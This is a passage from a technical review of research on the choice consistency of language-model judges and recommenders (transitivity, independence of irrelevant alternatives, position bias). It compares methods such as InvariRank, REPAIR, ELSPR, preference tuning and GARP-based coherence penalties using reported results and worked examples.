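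Scores computed this way also agreed better with direct comparisons. The share of pairs where the score and the comparison conflicted fell from 23.3 to 14.9 percent for Llama-3.1-70B and from 28.0 to 22.6 percent for GPT-4o. Scoring each text alone can still give different preferences from comparing texts directly, even when the scores are consistent with each other.

### A recommender that cannot compare its candidates

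Scoring each film alone usually takes one question per film. *One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) introduces InvariRank, a recommender that scores a whole menu in one pass while keeping the films separate inside the model. It was designed to make rankings independent of the order in which the films are listed, but the design should also satisfy IIA.

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes each token using information from earlier ones, through a mechanism called attention, so the third film's score in an ordinary list can depend on the first two films. The score can also depend on how far the film is from the description of the user in the text, because the model encodes the position of every token.

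InvariRank changes both of these:

1. It blocks attention between candidates, so the tokens describing a film can use only the instructions, the user's history and the film's own description.
2. It numbers every film's tokens as if that film came directly after the user's history.

The score is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens in the film's description. It depends only on the user's history and that film, so it has the form g(u, x). IIA requires both changes. Without the second, inserting a film near the top of the list would push the films after it further from the user's history and could change their scores.

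Bito and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B on film ratings from MovieLens-32M and book ratings from Amazon. Each training example contained up to 20 of a user's past ratings and a menu of 25 items. They trained the models with LambdaRank, which takes pairs where the user liked one item more than the other and adjusts the model to score the better item higher. It gives more weight to pairs whose order matters most for the quality of the whole ranking. Although training compares items, the finished model scores each one separately.

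The table compares InvariRank with models that had the same training but ordinary attention and positions. It shows accuracy as nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards putting relevant items near the top. It also shows the share of item pairs that switched places in the ranking when the menu was reordered, calculated from the reported Kendall's tau.

| Model and data | Accuracy, ordinary → InvariRank | Pairs that changed places, ordinary → InvariRank |
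|---|---|---|
| Llama, films | 0.849 → 0.817 | 5.7% → 0.6% |
| Mistral, films | 0.870 → 0.852 | 6.2% → 0.3% |
| Llama, books | 0.411 → 0.387 | 11.2% → 0.8% |
| Mistral, books | 0.462 → 0.417 | 13.0% → 0.8% |

InvariRank was 2 to 10 percent less accurate than the ordinary model, but far more accurate than a model without fine-tuning. Llama without fine-tuning had an accuracy of 0.238 on films. Repeatedly choosing one film at a time, the approach behind RISE, raised this only to 0.246, and about 11 percent of film pairs still changed places.

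Blocking attention produced most of the improvement. With that change alone, about 4 percent of film pairs switched order for Llama, compared with 23 percent when only the numbering was different.

If the scores followed the formula exactly, no pairs would change places. Small rounding errors, which can swap items whose scores are almost equal, could explain the remaining 0.3 to 0.8 percent. Adding an item could cause similar small changes. Bito and colleagues tested only menus of 25 items in different orders, so their experiment confirms order invariance almost completely but does not test IIA. A direct test would score 25 films, add a 26th, and check whether the first 25 scores stay the same.

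### What the guarantees cost

Comparing every pair of n films in both orders takes n × (n − 1) questions per user. The car assistant's 40 objects required 1,560 questions per context. The table compares the number of questions needed for 25 films, assuming the program stores all earlier answers.

| Method | Model calls for 25 films | Extra calls for a new film | Can the new film reorder the others? |
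|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair in both orders, ranked by wins | 600 | 50 | Yes |
| Separate score for each film | 25 | 1 | No |
| InvariRank | 1 | 1 | No, by design |

InvariRank uses little compute per menu once trained, but the training takes additional compute. It also requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide. TrustJudge needs as many calls as any other method that queries each pair in both orders, and it requires access to the model's probabilities.

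A program can make fewer model calls by comparing only some pairs. In *Preliminary Study on Pairwise Comparison and Aggregation Methods for Recommendation List Generation*, Tani, Shibata and Takama tried this with an LLM recommender for films and television. For each of 50 users, they mixed one title that the user had rated highly with 19 random ones. They chose the pairs whose outcome was most uncertain, fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the answers, and repeated the process five times to see how stable the ranking was.

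With 5 comparisons, the user's title ranked in the top ten 42 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a random ranking. With 50 comparisons, about a quarter of the 190 possible pairs, this rose to 72 percent. The correlation between rankings from repeated runs also rose, from 0.42 to 0.73. Doubling the number of comparisons to 100 didn't improve either result further. But the model judges each pair only once, so the procedure doesn't cancel position bias.

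Scoring films separately also discards information about how they go together. If a user wants three varied films for a weekend, the three highest scorers might still all be from the *Alien* series. A model that scores the whole menu together can account for this, but InvariRank cannot. Bito and colleagues acknowledge that blocking attention between items may remove useful comparisons, and they suggest allowing limited interaction that still ignores order. Such a model could recommend a more varied set, but it would no longer guarantee IIA if one film's score could depend on the others.

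## Fine-tuning on preference data with the contradictions removed

A developer can also apply rank aggregation to a model's training data instead of its answers, so that the model learns from comparisons without cycles. The training method is supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on example questions with the desired answers. The developer hopes the model will then answer new questions consistently without a program to correct it, but fine-tuning doesn't guarantee this because the model still answers each question separately.

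The two main experiments both measured transitivity in LLM judges. In both, fine-tuning on cleaned data made the judges more consistent, but fine-tuning on uncleaned data produced more than half of the improvement.

### Repairing a set of comparisons

Liu and colleagues call their method REPAIR. It starts from labels that record which of two summaries of the same text people thought was better. People usually compare only some of the pairs, and their labels can contradict one another. REPAIR turns these labels into new training data in four steps:

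1. Calculate each summary's win–loss rate, dividing by the number of comparisons it took part in.
2. Rank the summaries of each text by this rate.
3. Write out every comparison that the ranking implies, leaving out pairs that tie.
4. Optionally, add a negated version of each question, which asks which summary is worse.

Suppose people compared four summaries and said that A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and A beats D. The first three labels form a cycle.

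| Summary | Wins | Losses | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | +1/3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The ranking puts A first, B and C tied, and D last. The new data keep "A beats B" and "A beats D", reverse "C beats A", and drop "B beats C". They also add two comparisons that nobody made, "B beats D" and "C beats D". The resulting five comparisons contain no cycle.

REPAIR can remove a cycle without correcting the mistake that caused it. If the wrong label was "A beats B", the true order is B, C, A, D, and REPAIR has kept the mistake and reversed a correct label. It can also lose correct labels when there is no cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, then B and C both have a rate of 0, so the new data leave out the comparison between them.

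### What repair added to ordinary fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 14,800 human comparisons of summaries, about six per text, from the *Summarize from Feedback* dataset. The labels were already almost free of cycles, scoring 98.4 on s_tran(5), the share of five-item sets without a cycle. The researchers therefore flipped 10 percent of the labels at random, which lowered the score to 87.6.

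REPAIR turned this noisy set into 30,900 consistent comparisons, and adding the negated questions brought the total to 61,800. The table shows how the model did on 200 test texts after training on each set.

| Training data | Agreement with people | Transitivity, s_tran(5) | Verdict unchanged by swapping | Answer reversed when asked which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 81.1 | 70.2 | 63.8 |
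| Noisy | 70.3 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 61.0 |
| Repaired | 70.1 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 60.8 |
| Repaired, with negated questions | 69.7 | 95.2 | 90.5 | 87.9 |

Fine-tuning on the repaired data raised transitivity by 14.3 points over the untuned model, and fine-tuning on the noisy data raised it by 10.8. For order invariance, the gains were 21 points with the repaired data and 18.2 with the noisy data. The model trained on the noisy labels was also more transitive than the labels themselves.

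The way the researchers added noise helps to explain this. Suppose a share p of people prefer summary A to summary B. After 10 percent of the labels flip at random, the share of labels that favour A is

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

If p is above one half, the new share is too. For example, 70 percent becomes 66 percent. Random flips therefore weaken every preference but on average don't reverse any of them, so a model that sees thousands of labels can still learn which kind of summary people prefer.

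Real contradictions may do more harm than flipped labels. If people judge some pairs on accuracy and others on style, their labels could form a cycle no matter how many the researchers collect. Liu and colleagues did not train a model on the unflipped labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether REPAIR helps with the mistakes people actually make.

The model learned narrowly. The last column of the table gives the consistency between its answers to "which is better?" and "which is worse?", where random answers would score 50. Training on "which is better?" slightly lowered this score, and only training on the negated questions raised it, to 87.9.

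Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on MS MARCO, a collection of search queries, using 800 queries for training and 200 for testing, each with ten candidate passages. Transitivity was 74.2 in the untuned model, 86.7 after fine-tuning on noisy data and 91.3 after fine-tuning on repaired data. Order invariance was 68.5, 81.1 and 85.9, respectively. The training labels came from rankings by GPT-3.5-turbo instead of from people. A ranking has no cycles, so the researchers presumably added any contradictions in the noisy data, which makes this an easy case for REPAIR.

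### Cleaner data or more data

REPAIR doubled the number of comparisons, so its extra gain could come from more data rather than from cleaning. To separate the two effects, one appendix to the paper gives results for training on a random sample of the repaired data, equal in size to the noisy set. Another gives results for the full repaired set with the same baselines.

| Training data | Agreement with people | Transitivity, s_tran(5) | Verdict unchanged by swapping |
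|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 84.7 | 68.2 |
| Noisy | 71.3 | 92.4 | 79.6 |
| Repaired, same size as noisy | 69.1 | 96.3 | 88.9 |
| Repaired, full size | 70.5 | 97.5 | 89.4 |

With dataset size held equal, training on the repaired data raised transitivity by 3.9 points and order invariance by 9.3. Using the full repaired set added only 1.2 and 0.5 points, so the amount of data explains little of the gain. Agreement with people fell by 2.2 points at equal size, which Liu and colleagues attribute to information lost in the sampling. With only 200 test texts, the drop could also be due to chance.

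A better ranking method may avoid the loss. With a Bradley–Terry model in place of the win–loss rate, the full repaired set gave a transitivity score of 98.6 and an order invariance score of 91.0. Agreement with people was 71.2, almost the same as with noisy data. Elo, the rating system used in chess, gave similar results.

The gain in order invariance may come from training on each pair in both orders rather than from removing contradictions. The repaired data have a perfect commutativity score, which suggests that they include both orders, while the original data have no such score. If so, the repaired set contains about 15,450 different pairs, only slightly more than the original 14,800, and most of the added data are the same pairs swapped round. Seeing both orders could teach a model to ignore position even if the labels still contained cycles. Training on the noisy labels in both orders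 would have tested this, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

The scores also differ between the main experiment and the appendices. The untuned model's transitivity is 81.1 in the main experiment and 84.7 in the appendices, a gap as large as the gain from repair. Order invariance after training on noisy data is 88.4 in one set of results and 79.6 in the other. The paper gives no error bars. Still, training on repaired data gave higher transitivity than training on noisy data in the main experiment, with datasets of equal size, and on MS MARCO, so the effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

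### Dropping a teacher's contradictory verdicts

Yu and colleagues worked with contradictions that a model had produced itself. Developers often build a small judge by distillation, fine-tuning it on the verdicts of a larger teacher model. If the teacher contradicts itself, the small judge may learn to do the same. The researchers' method, ELSPR, removes the verdicts that cause the contradictions and, unlike REPAIR, doesn't add new verdicts.

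The teacher was Qwen2.5-Max. It compared answers by 14 models to questions from AlpacaEval, giving a verdict on each pair in both orders. ELSPR then processed the verdicts on each question:

1. It drew an arrow from the losing answer to the winning one if the teacher chose the same winner in both orders, and arrows in both directions if the verdict changed with the order.
2. It found the strongly connected components, the groups that Karnysheva and colleagues' program treats as ties.
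3. Within each group, it ranked the answers by the number of arrows pointing to them, treating equal numbers as a tie.
4. It kept the teacher's verdicts that agreed with the resulting ranking and dropped the rest, about a fifth of the total.

This filter removes much of the teacher's position bias from the training data, as well as cycles. If the teacher chose a different winner when the order of the two responses was swapped, at most one of its verdicts can match the ranking, so ELSPR always drops at least one.

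The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on each of AlpacaEval's five question sets, once with all the teacher's verdicts and once with the cleaned ones. They tested the resulting judges on answers from seven other models.

### A measure that one verdict can swing

Yu and colleagues measure intransitivity by the share of answers that belong to a strongly connected group of three or more, excluding groups in which every pair is tied. This measure gives much higher values than the share of triples that form a cycle, and the two are not comparable. The table shows both measures for four hypothetical judges of seven answers.

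| Judge | Answers in tangled groups | Triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the answers consistently, except that the last beats the first | 100% | 14% |
| Ranks them consistently, but neighbouring pairs change with order | 100% | 0% |
| Tosses one coin for each pair | 96% | 25% |
| Always picks the answer shown first | 0% | 0% |

In the top row, one inconsistent verdict out of 21 links all seven answers in a loop. The next row has no cycle of strict preferences, but the ties form a path from the worst answer back to the best. This measure can therefore fall because there are fewer cycles, because fewer verdicts change with the order in which the answers are presented, or, as in the last row, because the judge's verdicts depend only on that order, which makes every pair a tie.

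The next table gives the measure for each question set. The fine-tuned judges were trained and tested on the same set of questions, though the answers came from different models.

| Question set | Teacher | Untuned | All verdicts | Random fifth dropped | Cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful_Base | 63.7% | 82.8% | 62.0% | 60.6% | 44.9% |
| Vicuna | 75.4% | 78.9% | 57.5% | 63.6% | 43.9% |
| Oasst | 64.3% | 83.4% | 55.8% | 58.8% | 47.0% |
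| Koala | 71.5% | 81.0% | 64.3% | 60.4% | 48.5% |
| Self-Instruct | 65.0% | 81.5% | 59.7% | 57.1% | 49.0% |

Removing the contradictions helped on every set. Dropping a random fifth of the verdicts gave about the same results as keeping them all, so the gain doesn't come from training on less data.

Each judge's headline figure is an average over all five test sets. The untuned model scored 81.5 percent, training on all the verdicts lowered this to 64.3 percent, and training on the cleaned verdicts lowered it to 50.5 percent. Ordinary distillation thus accounts for 17 of the 31 points, a smaller share than in Liu and colleagues' experiment. This may be because the teacher's contradictions were not random. The judge trained on all the verdicts scored close to the teacher's own 68 percent, as if it had learned the teacher's inconsistencies along with its preferences.

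A repeat with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a similar result. Its average was 70.3 percent before tuning, 60.6 percent after tuning on all the verdicts, and 48.1 percent after tuning on the cleaned ones. Cleaning raised the Qwen judges' agreement with people only slightly, from 66.5 to 67.1 percent.

The gain was much smaller when Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a prompt that allowed ties. On average, cleaning lowered the measure from 78.5 to 75.1 percent, but on the Vicuna questions the measure rose from 83.2 to 85.9 percent. The researchers point out that on those questions the judge trained on all the verdicts declared more ties than the judge trained on the cleaned data (10.1 percent against 6.1 percent), and groups made up entirely of ties don't count as intransitive.

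These results don't show why cleaning works. The verdicts that ELSPR drops probably compare answers of similar quality, so the cleaned data contain a larger share of cases with a clear winner. They also contain less position bias. A useful control would drop only the verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. If a judge trained on the remaining data did as well as one trained on ELSPR's, finding the cycles would be unnecessary.

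### New topics and new wordings

Cleaning also helped on questions that the judges had not trained on. It lowered the average from 65.4 to 51.5 percent when a judge was tested on the other four question sets. The fall was almost the same on the judge's own set, from 59.9 to 46.7 percent. However, all five sets contain everyday requests to chatbots, and the test always used the same prompt and answers from the same seven models.

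A judge can be consistent in a new domain but inaccurate. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how well judges' scores agreed with reference scores, not how consistent they were. It found that for domains without training data, prompting a large model worked better than fine-tuning it on data from elsewhere. Fine-tuning slightly improved agreement on conciseness and readability but worsened it on factuality.

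A broader test of transfer used choices under uncertainty. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, fine-tuned six small models on answers that a program had computed from one rule, so the training data could not contain contradictions. In one example, the model estimates the chance that a student will drop out and decides whether to offer support. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to help a student who drops out costs 1,000. Offering support therefore has the lower expected cost when the chance of dropping out is above

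100 ÷ (100 + 1,000) = 9.1 percent

The researchers first asked each model five times for the probability alone and averaged its answers. They then trained the model to respond with that average and the decision it implied. The models therefore learned to act on their own estimates, whether or not those estimates were accurate.

Before fine-tuning, between a quarter and a half of each model's direct answers contradicted the probability it had stated in the same reply. Fine-tuning lowered this error rate for every model. The researchers also kept some topics and some ways of describing the costs out of the training data:

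- **New topics:** the error rate was within 3 percentage points of the rate on familiar topics for five of the six models, and lower for the sixth.
- **New descriptions:** when the test used a type of description absent from training, such as bets instead of insurance, the models still got 16 to 43 percent of decisions wrong. They did better if the training data included a related description.

Training the models to write out the calculation gave the lowest error rates overall. But on new types of description, three of the six models did worse than their untuned versions did with a chain-of-thought prompt. By contrast, mentioning the costs changed a model's stated probability two to three times as much on new topics as on familiar ones, while new types of description made little difference.

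These tests check whether a model's choices between two options are consistent with its beliefs. They don't test transitivity or independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). But together with Liu and colleagues' negated questions, they suggest that a rule for choosing transfers more easily to a new topic than to a new form of question, such as a menu of three films for a model trained on pairs.

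### From pairs to larger menus

REPAIR and ELSPR train only on pairs, and even perfectly transitive answers about pairs don't determine what a model will choose from larger menus. If fine-tuning leads the model to value each film separately and pick the most valuable one from any menu, its choices will satisfy IIA. If the model learns only how to compare two texts, adding a film to the menu could still change which of the others it picks. Neither experiment tested which of these happens.

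Buchanan and Foster's results show that untuned models can satisfy transitivity without satisfying IIA. Some models never violated transitivity in their test, yet their odds changed when the researchers added an inferior portfolio. Even if cleaned data made a recommender perfectly transitive, its preferences could still depend on the menu.

Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on choices that all came from one formula. It gives each portfolio a value V, where μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation and β the strength of the aversion to risk:

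V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

The researchers trained the model towards two target attitudes to risk. For example, suppose one portfolio has a return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10, and another has a return of 12 percent and a standard deviation of 50. With β = 0.0001, which is close to indifference to risk, their values are about 5.0 and 11.7, so the model should choose the riskier portfolio. With β = 0.0045, their values are about 4.4 and 0.1, so it should choose the safer one. After training, the model's choices closely matched the targets.

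A chooser that followed this formula exactly would satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but the training offered only two portfolios at a time. A model could match the formula on every pair and still change its odds of choosing one portfolio over the other when a third is added.

Little of this research concerns recommenders. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) does, and it tests both a warning in the prompt and fine-tuning on synthetic data as ways to stop recommenders from picking options for biased reasons. In the most severe cases, the warning raised GPT-4o's accuracy by up to 21 percent. This shows that a prompt can make a recommender give more weight to quality, but not that it can keep the recommender's preferences fixed when the set of options changes. No published study appears to measure independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) before and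 after fine-tuning on comparisons with the contradictions removed.

REPAIR would be easy to extend to larger menus. Once it has ranked four films, it could list all eleven menus of two or more, instead of just the six pairs, and label each with its highest-ranked film. These examples would satisfy contraction consistency by construction. With ten films there are 1,013 menus, so a developer would probably train on a sample. To test whether the model had learned to choose consistently, the developer could train it only on menus of two and three films, then give it larger menus of unfamiliar films. The test would remove one unchosen film at a time and shuffle the order.

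## Training on preferences, and training for consistency itself

REPAIR and ELSPR change the training data but keep the ordinary method, in which a model learns one desired answer to each question. Most chatbots also go through preference fine-tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to the same question, with the better one labelled. This training usually assumes that preferences are transitive, but that doesn't make the finished model's choices transitive. A newer proposal is to train for consistency directly, by penalising a model when its choices contradict one another.

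### A transitive reward and an intransitive model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer first trains a reward model, which scores each answer to a prompt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the standard version, which uses a Bradley–Terry model to fit the scores to people's choices between pairs of answers. Because the scores are numbers, they always put the answers to a prompt in order. The developer then trains the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Without the penalty, the language model learns to exploit errors in the reward model and gets high scores for bad answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also relies on the Bradley–Terry model, but it trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

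This training only compares answers to the same prompt. "*Alien* or *Fargo*?" and "*Fargo* or *Heat*?" are different prompts, so a reward model could give these scores:

| Prompt | Score of the first film | Score of the second film |
|---|---|---|
| *Alien* or *Fargo*? | 1 | 0 |
| *Fargo* or *Heat*? | 1 | 0 |
| *Heat* or *Alien*? | 1 | 0 |

Each row is a valid Bradley–Terry ranking of two answers, but a model that follows all three rows has cyclic preferences. No label compares answers to different prompts, so the training data can rule out such a cycle only if they happen to cover related questions. Rawat shows that adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. A menu of three films is another prompt with its own scores, so the reward doesn't guarantee independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) or contraction consistency either.

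Even if the scores agree across prompts, the model can keep inconsistencies that it had before tuning. In the ideal case, where training finds the best balance between reward and penalty, the odds of picking film A over film B follow this rule:

log odds after = log odds before + (r(A) − r(B)) ÷ λ

Here λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ is 1 and the reward is 2 for *Alien*, 1 for *Fargo* and 0 for *Heat*. Before tuning, the model has no preference between *Alien* and *Fargo* or between *Fargo* and *Heat*, but it picks *Heat* over *Alien* 95 percent of the time, which is a log odds of 3. Tuning lowers that log odds by 2, the difference in reward, to 1, so the model still picks *Heat* over *Alien* 73 percent of the time. It now also picks *Alien* over *Fargo* 73 percent of the time and *Fargo* over *Heat* 73 percent of the time, so its preferences form a cycle even though the reward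 is transitive.

Halving the penalty to 0.5 would remove the cycle in this example but increase the risk that the model exploits the reward. A habit of picking the first film listed persists in the same way unless the reward outweighs it.

A transitive reward can also misrepresent everyone whose preferences went into it. Rawat describes a proof by Ge and colleagues (2024) that, when the reward is a weighted sum of an option's features, a Bradley–Terry fit can rank one option above another even though everyone prefers the second. In Rawat's simulation of such a case, this happened in all 30 runs with the largest samples. A rule that counted majority wins and respected unanimous preferences never made this mistake.

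### Base models and chat models

A direct test would measure the same model's consistency before and after preference tuning. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) comes closest. It compares five base Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, to their Chat or Instruct versions. A base model has only learned to continue text, while Meta trained the Chat and Instruct versions further to follow instructions and hold conversations.

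The models chose between gambles taken from experiments on people, in which a better chance of winning comes with a smaller prize. One pair offers a 7 in 24 chance of 5.00 or an 8 in 24 chance of 4.75. The gambles came in five sets of five, and each model saw every pair in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds. Each model therefore made 20 choices for each pair in each format, and the models made 60,000 choices in total.

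Song and colleagues applied two tests of transitivity to the choice probabilities. One was weak stochastic transitivity, which requires the majority choices to fit a ranking. The other asked whether the model could be drawing each answer at random from several rankings, which for five options requires every triple to satisfy:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Each test used a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data support the transitive model with how well they support a model without that restriction. A factor below 0.316 counted as a violation of transitivity.

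| Versions | Bayes factors | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 300 | 0 |
| Chat or Instruct | 300 | 11 |

Seven of the 11 violations came from one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Of the 11, ten were failures of the mixture test and one was a failure of weak stochastic transitivity, so clear evidence of a cycle in the majority choices was very rare, even in the tuned models.

The base models may have passed because they had few preferences to contradict. If a model answers at random, every probability is about one half, and 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, well below the limit of 1. A model that always picks the first gamble also passes, because Song and colleagues pooled the answers from both orders, which makes every probability one half. When they let the base version of Llama 3 8B write freely, it chose the first gamble, then the second, then neither, so they restricted all the models to a single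 token.

A model with a clear ranking can still fail the mixture test if some of its preferences are stronger than others. So the violations could mean that tuning made preferences stronger rather than less orderly. Song and colleagues suggest instead that tuning may have made the answers more variable, but purely random variation moves probabilities towards one half, which makes the test easier to pass.

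The results also don't isolate the effect of preference tuning. Chat and Instruct models go through supervised fine-tuning as well, and either stage could have caused the violations. The prompts also differed, with the question in chat formatting for the tuned models and in plain text for the base models. A better comparison would test one model after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference tuning, with identical prompts.

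### What preference tuning teaches a recommender

When developers apply DPO to a recommender, the preferred answer is usually the item a user chose next, and the rejected one is an item the user never interacted with. Park, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *More Than What Was Chosen*, write the quantity that training minimises as:

loss = −log σ(g(chosen) − g(rejected))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. An item's score g is a constant times the logarithm of the tuned model's probability of writing the item divided by the starting model's. Training lowers the loss by making the chosen item more likely relative to the rejected one.

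Such a pair is weak evidence of a preference. In Park and colleagues' data, the rejected items are random picks from the whole catalogue, so the user may never have seen them as options. Someone who watched *Alien* when *Heat* was not on offer did not choose *Alien* over *Heat*.

Park and colleagues raise a different problem, that people's choices are noisy. A user who always watches romances might pick an action film because a friend is visiting. They had a language model write a reason for recommending each item and rate, from 1 to 7, how well the reason fitted the user's history. About 30 percent of the items users chose on Amazon had no logical explanation in their earlier behaviour. In 32 to 40 percent of cases, depending on the product category, at least one of two random alternatives scored higher than the chosen item.

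Their method, C-APO, trains the recommender to rank the chosen item first, then the more fitting of the two alternatives, then the other. It also multiplies each score difference in the loss by a weight:

w = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

The μs are the two items' ratings, the σs are the uncertainties in those ratings, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small trained network adjusts the ratings. If the chosen item is rated 6 and the alternative 3, each with an uncertainty of 1, the weight is 0.98. If the chosen item is rated 3 and the alternative 5, with the same uncertainties, the weight is 0.08, so the pair has little influence on training.

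Park and colleagues report better recommendations and explanations than most of about 20 other methods, and a 1.65-fold relative improvement in click-through rate in a live test. None of these results measures transitivity or IIA. "Coherent" here means that a recommendation fits the user's history. A recommender could do this well and still change its pick when more options are added.

The training labels for any one user contain no contradictions, because each user contributes a single ranking of three items. The consistency of the recommender's choices depends on how a service uses it. Suppose the prompt contains only the user's history, and a program recommends whichever film on the menu the model is most likely to write. Each film's score is then independent of the other films on the menu, so the choices satisfy transitivity, IIA and contraction consistency. If the prompt lists the menu,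 a film's score can change with the menu, so the choices are no longer guaranteed to satisfy these conditions.

### Penalising contradictions

Andrews proposes training a model on a measure of its own inconsistency, which requires no human labels or correct answers. A program gives the model a role and a series of shopping problems, each with its own prices and budget. The program then checks the purchases against the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) and penalises the model by 1 minus the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI).

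Suppose the model has 10 to spend on two goods each time. When the prices are 1 and 2, it buys two units of the first good and four of the second, written (2, 4). When the prices are 2 and 1, it buys (4, 2).

1. At the first prices, (4, 2) would have cost 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8. The model could afford it with money to spare and bought (2, 4) instead.
2. At the second prices, (2, 4) would have cost 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 8. The model could afford that too, and bought (4, 2).

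Each purchase implies that the model prefers the bundle it bought, so the two purchases contradict each other. Each alternative cost 80 percent of the budget, so the contradiction disappears once the tester shrinks the budgets to that level. The index is therefore 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2.

| Bought at prices (1, 2) | Bought at prices (2, 1) | Cost of the other bundle | CCEI | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
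| (0, 5) | (5, 0) | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (2, 4) | (4, 2) | 8 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| (3, 3.5) | (3.5, 3) | 9.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| (4, 3) | (3, 4) | 11 | 1.00 | 0 |

The penalty shrinks gradually as the purchases become less contradictory, so training can reward small improvements, most of which a pass-or-fail test would not detect.

Andrews bases the proposal on a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat, which says that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function, a single way of scoring all bundles, could have produced every one of them. If a model's purchases pass, no other test of the same answers can rule out that it was maximising a utility function. This holds only for the answers already collected, so a model could pass 50 problems and fail on the 51st.

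The CCEI can miss a GARP violation when a bundle costs exactly the whole budget. Suppose the model buys (2, 4) at the first prices and 3⅓ units of each good at the second. The second bundle would have cost exactly 10 at the first prices, which was the whole budget, and (2, 4) would have cost only 8 at the second prices. These choices violate GARP, but even a tiny cut in the budgets removes the first comparison, so the CCEI is still 1. Andrews proves that such ties have zero probability if a program draws the prices at random from a continuous range and the model always spends its whole budget.

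A model can also easily get a zero penalty by always spending half its budget on each good, regardless of the prices or whom it is shopping for, because this never violates GARP. Andrews therefore presents the penalty as an addition to other training goals, not a replacement for them.

The proposal includes two similar penalties. One applies to probabilities and equals the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked from a Dutch book. For the model that assigned probabilities totaling 110 percent to a user liking and not liking *Alien*, this penalty is 0.05.

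The other penalty applies to investments whose payoffs depend on an uncertain event, and it is the closest of the three to the independence axiom for lotteries. It checks whether a single set of beliefs and a single utility function, with any degree of risk aversion, could explain all the choices. Suppose the two goods in the example are tickets, where the first pays 1 if it rains and the second pays 1 if it doesn't. Buying (2, 4) when the second ticket costs twice as much makes sense only if the model assigns dry weather at least twice the probability of rain. Buying (4, 2) at the reversed prices makes sense only if it assigns rain at least twice the probability of dry weather. The penalty for this pair is 0.5. The same purchases had a penalty of 0.2 under GARP, so the two scales are not comparable.

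Film recommendations have no prices, so GARP cannot test them directly. A similar test could have a model choose from every menu of two or more films that can be made from a set of four. There are eleven such menus, and the penalty would be the smallest share of choices that must be discarded for one ranking to explain the rest. If discarding one choice were enough, the penalty would be 1 ÷ 11, or about 0.09. Because the penalty changes only in steps of this size, it would reflect gradual improvement less well than the CCEI does.

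Andrews reports no training run, so the penalty's effect on a language model is unknown. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, doubt that it would work smoothly. They point out that a developer would have to decide how heavily to weight the penalty, that the penalty might disturb training in unexpected ways, and that the CCEI is very sensitive to how researchers design the budget problems.

### Models already trained on coherence

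The closest completed experiment on language models concerns beliefs. According to Andrews, *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim et al., 2026) found that models violate the martingale property, and that fine-tuning on a measure of self-consistency reduced the violations. The property requires that a forecast not drift on average as new data arrive. Suppose a model gives a 60 percent chance that a user will like *Alien*, then generates many possible next ratings by that user and forecasts again after each. The average of the new forecasts should still be 60 percent. The fine-tuning result is evidence that training can target coherence directly, but it concerns probabilities, not choices from a menu.

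Training for accuracy can also improve consistency. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues (2025) in which reinforcement learning on the outcomes of real forecasts reduced inconsistencies between the forecasts, although the training did not target consistency.

Aguiar and Kashaev applied GARP through the training data instead of a penalty. They fine-tuned Chronos-2, a model that forecasts series of numbers, not a language model, on 50 purchases from each of 50,000 artificial shoppers. For each purchase, a program drew a random bundle that used up the budget and kept it only if it didn't contradict the shopper's earlier purchases.

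The test used data from a real experiment in which 154 people each divided a budget among three assets 50 times. The model predicted each person's next choices from their first 35. Fine-tuning reduced the average error by 31 percent for the next choice and by 17 to 18 percent over the next 5, 10 or 15 choices. Over ten choices, fine-tuning improved the predictions for 121 of the 154 people.

Aguiar and Kashaev did not check the forecasts against GARP, so these results don't show whether the forecasts became more consistent. Only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP, so a perfect forecast of the other 134 people's choices would also violate it.

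The gain may not come from GARP. Even without the filter, the artificial purchases would teach the model that spending always adds up to the budget and that people usually buy less of a good when its price rises. A model fine-tuned on unfiltered random purchases would show how much the axiom contributes, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

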